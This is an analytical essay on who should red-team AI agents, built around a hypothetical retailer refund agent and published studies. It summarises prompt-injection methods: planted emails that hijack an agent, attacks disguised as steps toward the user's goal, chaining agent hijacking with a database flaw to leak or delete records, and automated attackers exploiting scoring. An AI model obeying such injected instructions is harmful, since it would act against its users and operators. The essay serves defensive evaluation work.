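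The people who do this work often have little standing. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One woman said managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Ren and colleagues link this to earlier research by Widder and others, who found that companies treat AI ethics duties as low-status "chores" and often give them to women.

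These interviews are good evidence that such things happen, but they don't show how often. Snowball sampling tends to find people who know one another, more than half of the participants had under a year's experience, and some of the paper's counts add up to 15 people instead of 17. Only two participants were women, so the researchers' suggestion that women were more alert to unfairness has little support. The keyword lists also reflect Chinese regulation, and a company elsewhere might have different bad practices.

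Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found a similar gap between finding problems and acting on them. They reviewed public accounts of six early exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The researchers suspect that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while an external team may recommend it but can't enforce it. Six early cases can't establish a rule, however. Companies also have little reason to publish red-team reports on models they never release, so a search of public reports would probably miss tests that did stop a launch.

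It is a fair criticism of responsible-AI teams that the people who would have to stop a launch are sometimes interns, but their authority and status are management choices rather than limits of the profession. Ren and colleagues' interviews support this view. The flaw in the weather system was an ordinary intrusion that any security professional would recognise, and the leaders shut that test down as well. Managers decide whether testing starts before the design is fixed, whom the testers report to, and whether the job goes to someone senior enough to challenge a product director.

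Feffer and colleagues list questions that would make some of these choices explicit. Before testing, a company should say what level of risk it accepts. Afterwards, it should say who must fix each problem, how anyone will check the fix, and who is accountable for it. The retailer could agree in advance to delay the refund agent's launch if testing finds advice likely to injure a customer, and to let only a named executive outside the product team overrule this, in writing. Then a tester who finds the swollen-battery answer a week before launch doesn't have to win an argument about whether it matters.

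The reply has limits. A company that wants to be second-worst won't sign such an agreement. And a responsible-AI lead with full power to stop a launch could still approve an agent whose logs are open to the internet, because the lead may not know to check for that.

### Outputs without permissions

Prompts and scoring guides produce transcripts, so a team that relies on them will mostly find flaws that show up there. If a story about bereavement gets an undeserved refund, a responsible-AI tester might report that the agent is too easily persuaded and stop there, while someone trained in exploitation would try the same story from fifty accounts. Some agents in Li and colleagues' tests wrongly reported success, and a tester who only reads replies may believe such a report.

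No one has directly measured how often responsible-AI teams miss such flaws, but Feffer and colleagues' survey of 104 research papers gives some indirect evidence. They classed 69 of the papers as dealing with "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, where people may disagree about what counts as harmful or how bad it is. Only 19 dealt with "consentive" risks, such as leaks of private information, which the researchers consider unacceptable in any context. Another 14 covered both kinds and two covered neither.

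The researchers think this emphasis is misplaced, partly because training a model to avoid arguable content can make it refuse harmless requests. But their search for papers used terms such as "jailbreak", which probably favoured work on forbidden content. Disagreement about a harm is also a poor reason to test for it less. People will disagree about whether the refund agent treats non-native writers of English unfairly, so the retailer needs someone used to judging such cases.

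In their case studies, crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to stay with risks where they could easily get a bad answer, and may have left more complex ones untested. A responsible-AI team with a week and a target number of findings could do the same, reporting many rude replies without ever testing the tools. A later section covers more direct evidence from experiments that compare testers with different backgrounds.

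### One programme or two

Some practitioners think the same programme should handle harmful content and security flaws, and others would keep them apart. Majumdar and colleagues argue for combining them, saying that AI red teaming concentrates on flaws in models and neglects the surrounding system and the people who use it. They would start by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, then continue red teaming through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the owner retires the system. Technical staff would look for model vulnerabilities, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, ethicists for conflicts of values, and domain specialists for effects in the real world. All of them would ask what the organisation did, or failed to do, that could make the system fail in use, a question that applies to both Air Canada's chatbot and a stolen password.

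Majumdar and colleagues argue for this without testing any team. They also concede that cybersecurity practices may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically and depend so much on their social setting. A programme this wide also risks becoming vague. Feffer and colleagues accept red teaming as a "big-tent idea" for many kinds of evaluation, but they think offering it as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater". They would use it alongside audits and impact assessments, and specify which risks each exercise covers.

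Google's AI bug-bounty programme, launched in October 2025, pays outsiders who report security and abuse flaws, but asks them to report content problems through the product's feedback button. Google said a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues" (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that the button records the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour. Content problems also need a different kind of repair, usually long-term training of the whole model.

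These are sensible reasons, but a feedback button only works if the user knows the answer is wrong. Moffatt trusted the chatbot and learned from the airline's employees that it was wrong. The boundary is also hard for an outsider to apply. SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections are out of scope, while attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data are in scope. Someone who gets the refund agent to obey a hidden instruction would have to know what damage the attack could do before deciding where to report it.

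OpenAI also runs two programmes but sorts the reports differently. Infosecurity Magazine reports that flaws which give users access beyond their permissions go to the security bounty rather than the newer safety bounty. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, staff from both programmes assess the safety submissions, and either programme may take one on. This seems better than expecting the finder to classify the flaw correctly.

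For other flaws that could directly harm users, OpenAI considers a reward case by case if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The swollen-battery answer might meet that condition, since the retailer could add a rule about damaged batteries. The unequal treatment of non-native English probably wouldn't, because no single conversation proves it and the fix may involve retraining the model. If a programme pays only for flaws with discrete fixes, people will mostly report those.

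Both companies' rules cover how outsiders report flaws and get paid, so they don't show that a company's own testers should work separately. Lin and colleagues want the two fields kept distinct, but they give a good reason for the testers to work together. A model trained hard to resist attacks may become less accurate or less fair with harmless input. If the security team tightens the refund agent against fake claims, the agent may reject more honest customers whose English is unusual. Someone has to rerun the fairness tests after the security fix, which is unlikely to happen if the two groups keep separate plans, so the retailer would do well to have one plan and one list of findings.

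### Systems that suit this team

A responsible-AI team can reasonably lead the testing of a system that only generates replies, holds no private data, and could cause harm mainly through bad answers. Examples are a chatbot that explains a store's returns policy without access to orders, and a homework helper for children. The product manager in Ren and colleagues' study worked on school education and wanted to test for misleading answers, which his colleagues called "not good" rather than harmful. A security team would have little reason to look for such answers.

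Even then, a penetration tester should spend a few days on the hosting and logs, and should confirm that the chatbot has no tools. The team also needs statistical help. If the refund agent approves 90% of valid claims in standard English and 85% of those in non-native English, testers would need about 690 claims of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Rewriting the same claims in both styles would probably reduce that number, but an ML researcher or statistician should design the comparison. Without one, the team might read forty emails, notice no difference and report that the agent is fair.

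The team depends on management for everything else it needs: a start date before the design is fixed, contact with real users, permission to go beyond any checklist, psychological care when the material is disturbing, and the written agreement about what delays a launch.

The refund agent is not in this group, because the responsible-AI team needs to work on it with someone who knows how to attack the order search and the payment limits. The same applies to any chatbot that gains new abilities. The retailer should repeat the security check whenever developers connect a tool, because a chatbot that could only explain the returns policy last month may now be able to look up orders.

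## Assigning the work to machine-learning researchers

The retailer could also have ML researchers test the refund agent, either its own or the vendor's, who already know the model because they fine-tuned it. Researchers can work out why a model fails, design a test around that reason, and write a program that runs the test thousands of times. Their training should also help them interpret the resulting percentage.

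A defence called prompt sandwiching shows why it matters to understand the reason an attack works. The defence repeats the user's request after any outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). A standard attack worked in 21% of scenarios, while attacks that a search program developed for this defence worked in 95%. Some of the successful attacks made the malicious task look like a step towards what the user wanted. Repeating the request doesn't stop these attacks, because obeying the attacker then looks like part of fulfilling it.

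### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test set is a list of attacks written before the test, often against other systems. The tester runs the list and reports the share of attacks that succeed. In an adaptive test, the tester studies the defence, tries an attack and revises the attack based on the result.

Suppose a company sells the retailer a filter for the refund agent's mail and shows that it stops all 500 emails in a public collection of prompt injections. If those emails were a random sample of what attackers will send, fewer than 0.6% of attacks would probably get through. They aren't a random sample, because attackers write their emails after the filter is in place and keep the ones that get through. The company may also have trained the filter on the same collection. New attacks that CAISI's red teamers wrote for one particular model worked far better than existing ones.

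Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to work. Some defences gave the model special instructions, some trained it on known attacks, some used filters, and some relied on a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers got above 90% for most of the defences. Their programs all repeatedly propose some attacks, score them, and use the best to propose the next batch. Against one model, whose developers had trained it to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate was 2% with a fixed set of attacks and 96% in the adaptive test.

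Even a model without any added defence can pass a fixed test. The standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but the search program succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A retailer that ran only the fixed test might have decided it didn't need a defence.

The researchers tested 2025 models, and newer ones resist attacks better. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, access to a filter's confidence scores. They studied whether a defence could be broken, not how much breaking it would cost a fraudster. A defence that survives an adaptive test might still fail against a better tester. Fixed sets of attacks remain useful for the cheaper job of checking after every update that old attacks haven't started working again.

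### What a success rate measures

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how easily a comparison of success rates can go wrong. They re-examined an earlier study in which one attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The newer method had 392 tries at each harmful request, while the older one had only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time.

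They then sent 160 requests to an old model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each with a high degree of randomness and no attack method. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In a large comparison by other researchers, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the success credited to clever attacks may have come from repeated tries.

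A judge here is whatever decides if an attack worked, usually another language model. If the true success rate is α, the judge will on average report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes it recognises and FPR is the share of failures it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time about each. The judge still reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens when it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second. If the vendor's fix makes the refund agent apologise at length before it refuses, a judge might mistake more refusals for consent, and a good fix would look useless.

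Results from human testers can mislead in the same way. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which people attacked models with and without various defences. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions worked without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% worked with it. Contestants chose how often to submit, so the two percentages may come from different people at different stages of learning. The filter itself probably didn't make the model weaker.

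The mistakes that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise come from well-cited ML papers, so even an ML researcher may miss such problems. When interviewing a researcher, the retailer could show them one of these comparisons and ask what is wrong with it.

### People against programs

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 400 days of logs from Crucible, their employer Dreadnode's site for practising attacks on AI systems. The logs covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand.

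Users chose whether to automate, and someone who writes a script is probably more skilled or more determined than someone who types a few prompts. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. The researchers had to infer from the logs which sessions were automated. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, so the label partly reflects persistence. They then used a classifier and two language models for less obvious cases.

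There may also be a bias in the other direction, if people turned to scripts only after failing by hand. The paper recommends combining human creativity with automated search, but users who mixed the two on a challenge solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. Manual solutions were quicker, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6, probably because people don't write scripts for easy puzzles. The study doesn't report how many users were ML researchers, so its evidence about automation doesn't show whether ML researchers did better than other users.

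Nasr and colleagues offer a closer comparison, because people and a search program attacked the same 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defence. The program succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries for each. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, but the contest had over 500 participants and the program ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two people. A single run of a 2025 search program was therefore about as good as one contestant who attempted every scenario and worse than all the contestants combined, although the contestants didn't put equal effort into every scenario.

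### OpenAI's automated attackers

In an account of its earlier research, OpenAI acknowledged that automated attackers often repeated known attacks or invented new ones that didn't work. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a better attacker, a language model trained to attack Atlas, a browser with an AI agent that can click and type for the user. The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. The attacker revises the injection several times before submitting a final version.

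In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sends the user's boss a resignation letter. The company reports that the attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. The company then trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

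This is good evidence that the attacker found something new, but OpenAI doesn't say how many strategies the attacker found, how large the human campaign was, or what the humans found that the attacker missed. The attacker could also read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders.

OpenAI later trained an attacking model and several defending models against one another (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The attacker, GPT-Red, earned rewards for valid attacks, and the defenders earned them for resisting and finishing their task. The researchers then took scenarios from a late-2025 competition, removed the human-written attacks, and had GPT-Red write its own against GPT-5.1. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%.

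GPT-Red had an advantage over the humans because it could test each attack on the defending model and improve it, while the human attacks were already on file. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for this work, did about as well as the humans when it had to write one attack without querying the defending model, and much better when it could query it. Some of GPT-Red's lead therefore comes from access rather than skill. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't.

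### What researchers tend to leave out

ML researchers who test agents are less prone to the usual complaint about ML researchers, which the SEI's literature comparison suggested, that they attack the model and ignore the system. OpenAI says the attacks on Atlas also led it to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. But GPT-Red's designers usually fixed in advance where each attack would go, such as the body of one email or the text of one web page. A program that starts from an email cannot discover that the retailer's log store is open to the internet.

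Sinha and colleagues report the criticism that research on jailbreaks leaves its threat models implicit. Recent papers are more explicit. Wallace and colleagues state that their attacker can change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files and has a limited number of queries. But an explicit threat model can still describe a different attacker from the one a deployed system faces. Their attacker sometimes sees the defender's full record, and often the probability of each token, whereas a stranger who emails the refund agent sees only the reply.

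Chouldechova and colleagues suggest writing down what counts as success, which goals attackers have and in what proportions, and the conditions they work under. For the refund agent, success might mean that the retailer pays out money it doesn't owe. Most attackers would want a refund, and a few would want customers' addresses. Each could send perhaps 50 emails a day and would see only the agent's answers. A researcher can turn these details into a test, but the retailer's fraud staff would have to supply most of them.

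Researchers also tend to report how often an attack succeeds without reporting how much harm it would do. Suppose one attack gets the refund agent to answer in verse 40% of the time, and another gets it to send a stranger a list of customers' addresses 0.5% of the time. A report that ranks flaws by success rate would put the verse above the leak. Researchers can't solve this well on their own. Someone from payments, privacy or customer service has to estimate the harm from a leaked address list, because it can't be determined from the model alone.

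The main open-source attack tools now get regular updates, so unmaintained code is less of an obstacle than it was. Researchers' own scripts are still a problem, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that published code often omits the calculation of the success rate. The retailer should ask for scripts that keep logs and that another employee can run after the researcher has left.

An organization staffing a red team should be careful about which research skill it pays for. One well-known gradient method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to tune a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. They agree here with the security practitioners who say real attackers don't compute gradients.

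### Builders who test their own model

The vendor's researchers would be convenient to hire because they already have the training data and tools. But they would be reporting flaws in their own product, and each serious one may lose the vendor a contract. They may also share the blind spots of the colleagues who trained the model, as one tester told Ren and colleagues in an interview.

Even honest builders can overestimate a model's robustness if they train and test it with the same attacker. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and then used GPT-Red to measure the improvement. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against the new model less than 4% of the time. To guard against overfitting, Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half, kept all agentic coding tasks out of the robustness training, and replayed attacks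 written by people. None of the human-written attacks worked once a person had corrected a grading error. Across the held-out attacks and tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time.

The same model looks nearly immune in one test and much weaker in another, and the developer designed most of the tests. The figure below 4% is also an average over attempts, so an attacker who keeps trying would probably succeed more often. This happened with GPT-5.6 Sol in the benchmark results that Schneier on Security quoted.

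One reasonable reply to the charge of a conflict of interest is that insiders can see more, as OpenAI argues about its access to the Atlas agent's reasoning. The other is that outsiders can get similar access. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British government's researchers non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The page doesn't list any findings and the arrangement is voluntary, but the arrangement shows that independent researchers can get good access.

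Researchers also sometimes publish results that embarrass their employers. Nasr and colleagues include Google DeepMind staff, and the defences they broke included Google's own Model Armor, which failed in about 90% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders can't know how many embarrassing results companies have left unpublished.

A retailer is unlikely to get a government institute to test its refund agent. Its contract with the vendor can instead require the vendor to give an outside tester a working copy of the agent, and allow the retailer to keep a set of test cases that the vendor never sees.

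### What automation leaves to people

Programs can do most of the work of writing variations, repeating runs and retesting after each fix. In the scenarios it broke, Nasr and colleagues' search program used a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. If one run of the refund agent costs five cents, the full 800 queries cost $40 per scenario, so there's little reason to pay someone to type hundreds of versions of the same email.

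The retailer can't use GPT-Red, since OpenAI describes its automated attackers as internal-only. But GPT-5.5's results suggest that a general-purpose model can attack a system well if it can query it. A security engineer could probably set up such an attack, with a researcher to check the design. Automation may therefore reduce the need for researchers as well as for people who write prompts by hand.

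People still have to choose the goals. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack a real vending machine in its office, where an AI agent talks to customers, orders stock and sets prices. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. People had supplied its three objectives, a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. A similar program would be a good way to look for undeserved refunds, but it wouldn't reveal that the agent gives bad advice about swollen batteries unless someone had made that a goal.

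GPT-Red has also had less training on multi-turn conversations, images and requests for forbidden content. A fraudster who tells the refund agent about a bereavement over four or five emails and attaches a photograph of a death certificate would be using both a multi-turn conversation and an image.

People also have to decide what counts as a failure, because some automated attackers learn to exploit the scoring. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, the defending model was told not to use symbols or pictograms, and an attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The scoring program would count an ordinary Chinese reply as a broken rule. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this kind of error.

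The requests in a test need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 10 supposedly harmful requests about political activities in a published test set. They judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, while seven requests were borderline and two were harmless. Another category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A responsible-AI specialist could have caught these problems before anyone spent money on computing. The same person should write the rule for deciding when the refund agent has treated a grieving customer badly.

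Automation may weaken testers' skills over time. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automating red teaming with automating content moderation, and argues that tools should support testers' judgement, expertise and well-being. The argument rests on analogy rather than measurement. Still, it's plausible that if a program does all the easy attacks, new testers will have nothing to practise on and won't be much use when a new kind of system arrives. The retailer could have junior staff attack the agent by hand for a day or two before they see the program's results.

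### Systems that suit researchers

ML researchers can reasonably lead when the question is about a model or a defence and the answer is a rate or a comparison. For example, they could lead tests of a new language model that isn't yet connected to tools, a malware classifier, or a prompt-injection filter that a company wants to sell to many customers. They could also lead a test of whether fine-tuning on old support emails made the refund agent's model more likely to repeat customers' phone numbers.

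Even when machine-learning researchers do the red teaming, a security tester should write or approve the threat model and check the servers that hold the model and its training data. Someone who understands the harm should define success before the runs start and read a sample of the transcripts. If the researchers helped build the model, someone else should choose part of the test and report its results directly to the person who decides on the launch.

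For the refund agent, researchers should build the adaptive search, measure how often each attack works, and repeat ordinary requests often enough to catch rare mistakes. They shouldn't lead alone, because the open log store and the missing limit across accounts are outside the model, and finding the bad battery advice depends on someone thinking to ask about batteries.

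## Evidence from AI testing on whether mixed teams find more

To prove that mixed teams find more flaws, someone would have to give several teams the same version of a system, access, instructions and number of hours, and vary only the skills on each team. For the refund agent, the retailer could plant flaws in a copy of the system and give it to teams of three. Some teams would have only penetration testers, some only responsible-AI staff, some only ML researchers, and some one of each. Judges would then score the reports without knowing which team wrote each one.

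The experiment would also need trios of different specialists who work separately, without communicating. Their pooled reports would probably cover more ground than those of three penetration testers. A mixed team that works together should beat these pooled reports only if its members help one another, for example by finding chained flaws. If it doesn't beat them, the retailer could commission three separate tests instead.

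Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this with AI red teams. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and the rest on automated attackers. The people ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals and security practitioners. But in their own experiment, the researchers used a program as the attacker and kept its expertise fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, lists a red team's composition among the factors that "can significantly influence the outcomes". This is plausible, but changing a team's composition could also lead it to find less.

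Feffer and colleagues' 2026 experiment does show why every team would need the same instructions. They turned five real sets of red-teaming instructions into 45 versions and had the same program make 22,500 attacks on five models. The attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad kind of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm, although these two patterns rest on only the five original sets. People may respond differently from programs, but if the retailer gave its security team a one-line brief and its mixed team a page of examples, it couldn't tell whether the skills or the brief had caused any difference in results.

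The amount of work required may explain why nobody has done the experiment. Suppose mixed teams find 10 of 20 planted flaws on average and other teams find 8, with a standard deviation of 3 for both. The experiment would need about 36 teams of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each team of three works for a week, comparing just two kinds of team takes 216 person-weeks of skilled work.

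### CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent

The closest real case is CAISI's 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web, runs code and acts in a user's online accounts. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI agent security. Early access helped the team understand the product's architecture, and it later attacked the released version.

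The team found two new conventional software vulnerabilities. At first it thought OpenAI's security measures made them useless to an attacker. It then bypassed those measures by combining the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, a prompt injection that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. The full attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

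OpenAI hasn't published the technical details, but attacks like this generally depend on combining two weaknesses. The attacker can't reach the software flaw from outside, so they hijack an agent that is already inside the barrier and have it trigger the flaw. The flaw then lets the attacker go beyond what the agent's designers allow, which hijacking the agent alone normally wouldn't do.

Something similar could happen with the refund agent. Suppose the retailer's order search runs any database command that someone puts in the order-number field. Customers can't use the search directly, so a penetration tester rates the flaw as minor. An ML researcher finds that an email can make the agent search for any text the email contains. An ordinary search returns one order at most, so the researcher rates this as minor too. But if the email contains a database command, the agent may fetch every customer's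 address or delete the records. The two testers could discover this by sharing their findings.

OpenAI credits CAISI's "multidisciplinary approach" for the attack. The case shows that a real product contained a chained flaw, and that someone who knows about hijacking can turn a harmless-looking software flaw into a serious one. It doesn't show that mixed teams find more flaws, because no single-profession team spent the same time on the same product. A penetration tester who had read about prompt injection might have made the connection alone. OpenAI also doesn't say how many people took part, how long they worked, or whether the two kinds of expertise belonged to different people.

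*CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds little. It describes CAISI's staff as scientists with expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity, then refers readers to the companies' posts. Most of what outsiders know about the test therefore comes from the company whose product had the flaws.

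The team was also unusually experienced, as CAISI had published its own hijacking tests in January 2025. A retailer shouldn't expect the same result from a penetration tester and an ML researcher who first meet when the test begins. The team initially dismissed the two vulnerabilities, so the extra time it spent on them may have mattered as much as its range of skills.

OpenAI's own post says that CAISI initially judged the vulnerabilities useless, whereas CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes that judgement to OpenAI's engineers. CyberScoop's version would provide at least a rough comparison, since one team would have dismissed flaws that another exploited, but OpenAI is the more direct source.

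CyberScoop reports a similar success at Anthropic, where American and British government researchers found a jailbreak so serious that the company restructured its safeguards. Anthropic likewise praised the combination of security and machine-learning expertise. Such accounts are also subject to selection bias, because companies are unlikely to publish a blog post about a mixed team that finds nothing.

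### The other people who tested ChatGPT Agent

Several other groups tested the same product, mostly to see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The table below combines details from OpenAI's safety report on the product, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), and the company's later post about the government tests.

| Testers | Skills | Time | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network | PhDs relevant to biosafety, plus earlier biosafety red teaming | Unknown | 179 submissions, 16 of them above OpenAI's risk thresholds |
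| UK AI Security Institute | AI red teaming and biosecurity | Four rounds, hours unknown | Seven universal attacks |
| FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation | Unknown | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| Two virologists from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | PhDs and 6 and 10 years of work with dangerous viruses | About 10 hours | The agent cited obscure publications more accurately than earlier models and could handle longer, multi-part requests |
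| Seven invited experts | Biosafety and biosecurity | 3 to 5 hours each | An average success rating of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried |
| Several cybersecurity organisations | Cybersecurity testing | Unknown | Prompt injections, which OpenAI keeps confidential |

These findings are of different kinds. The seven invited experts used a version without the usual refusals to measure what the agent knew, while the 16 biosafety specialists tried to break its safeguards. The specialists considered 110 of their submissions unsafe and sent in the other 69 for OpenAI to check, including 25 in which the agent seemed too cautious. For each of the 16 most serious submissions, OpenAI then either fixed the problem or decided that its policy allowed the content.

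A universal attack is a single method that gets past the safeguards for many different requests. The UK institute found seven, which OpenAI later reproduced in early versions of ChatGPT Agent. FAR.AI found three vulnerabilities that got past some but not all layers of defence. FAR.AI also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning, which could become a single point of failure.

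None of the published biology findings matches CAISI's two vulnerabilities. CAISI showed how an attacker could take over someone else's session, while the biology testers looked for dangerous information that the user might get. This lack of overlap doesn't show that using several professions helps, because OpenAI had given the groups different tasks. If a retailer asks one team about payments and another about product safety, their reports will hardly overlap, whatever the teams' professions.

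The 16 specialists, the UK institute and FAR.AI all attacked the biological safeguards, so the overlap among their findings would be more informative, but OpenAI doesn't say which findings were duplicates. FAR.AI's three partial vulnerabilities might all be parts of the UK institute's seven attacks, or none might be. The counts are also hard to compare, because one submission could contain several conversations and two submissions could use the same trick.

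The overlap between CAISI's findings and those of the cybersecurity organisations is also unknown, because OpenAI withheld the organisations' findings to avoid helping attackers. But OpenAI calls the vulnerabilities CAISI found "novel", and they were present in the released product, so the earlier testers probably missed them. Those testers may have included people who understood models, in which case a mixed team missed the vulnerabilities.

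The UK institute's mixed team found seven universal attacks and FAR.AI found three partial ones, but this difference is very weak evidence about the skills on either team. FAR.AI had 40 hours, while the UK team started in May 2025 and worked through four rounds of attacks and fixes, beginning with an older model and older safeguards. The UK team could also read OpenAI's internal policy and the monitoring models' reasoning, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI says some of the failures would have been much harder to find without this access.

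Press coverage has oversimplified the comparison. VentureBeat reported that 16 "PhD security researchers" had 40 hours to test the agent and that the red team found seven universal exploits. The number of people, the hours and the findings each come from a different group, and the 16 people had PhDs relevant to biosafety rather than security. No single team matched this description, so the figures would be a poor basis for planning the refund agent's test.

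### Identity and profession

The best-controlled comparison of testers' backgrounds concerns identity rather than profession. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind and Google, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot in January 2024. Each person received instructions on which safety rule to try to break. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also included a gender, an ethnic group or a combination to target. The researchers assigned about half of these attacks to members of the targeted group and the rest to outsiders, expecting members to be more familiar with the hateful remarks and stereotypes used against them.

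Group members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for outsiders. When the researchers counted violations of any rule, members succeeded in 41% and outsiders in 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.30 and p = 0.10), but the 95% confidence interval for the second, calculated from its p-value, runs from about −1 to +13 percentage points, so group members could still have had a sizeable advantage.

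Identity did affect how people judged the conversations. Annotators who belonged to the targeted group said the chatbot had broken a rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders (p = 0.01). (The main text gives 30% for outsiders, but the tables give 38% or 39%.) For hate speech alone, the figures were 50% and 41%. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. The study had no independent standard for checking these judgements, so more objections don't necessarily mean better judgement.

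For the refund agent, this suggests that people who speak English as a second language should help judge whether its replies treat customers like them fairly. The study is weaker evidence that they would be better at provoking unfair replies.

Weidinger and colleagues also had medical professionals and fact-checkers assess conversations in their own fields, on the assumption that experts judge them more reliably. They didn't report how laypeople would have judged the same conversations, so the study doesn't show what a team would miss if it were diverse in gender and ethnicity but made up entirely of software engineers.

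The researchers also compared what different red-teaming exercises had covered. They sorted conversations from their own study (STAR), an earlier Anthropic exercise and a 2023 contest at DEF CON into 20 topics, along with conversations that ordinary users had flagged as bad. Passwords and account security made up 12% of the DEF CON conversations but under 1% of the STAR and Anthropic sets. Bias about gender and race made up 25% of the STAR conversations and 1% of the DEF CON ones.

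This doesn't show that hackers look for passwords and other people look for bias, because STAR's instructions told people to attack particular genders and races, and the exercises used different models. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the users' complaints, but no more than 1.3% of any red-team set. The sorting into topics may partly reflect differences in style, and a related topic, recommendations and fact-seeking, was more evenly spread. But if the figures are even roughly right, adding another kind of attacker won't help much unless someone also asks for advice the way a customer would.

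### Workshops and public contests

Few studies compare professions, partly because the people who do this research have similar backgrounds. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners, of whom 15 were PhD students and only three were from industry. All 22 had a background in computer science, so no analysis of that group could measure what a nurse or a fraud investigator would add.

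*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes a workshop whose organisers put both clinicians and technical people, such as computer scientists, on every team of three to five. The teams looked for mistakes that well-meaning health workers might run into, so clinical knowledge was clearly relevant. But because every team was mixed, nobody can say whether they did better than teams of clinicians would have. The organisers could have tested this by making a few teams all-clinical or all-technical.

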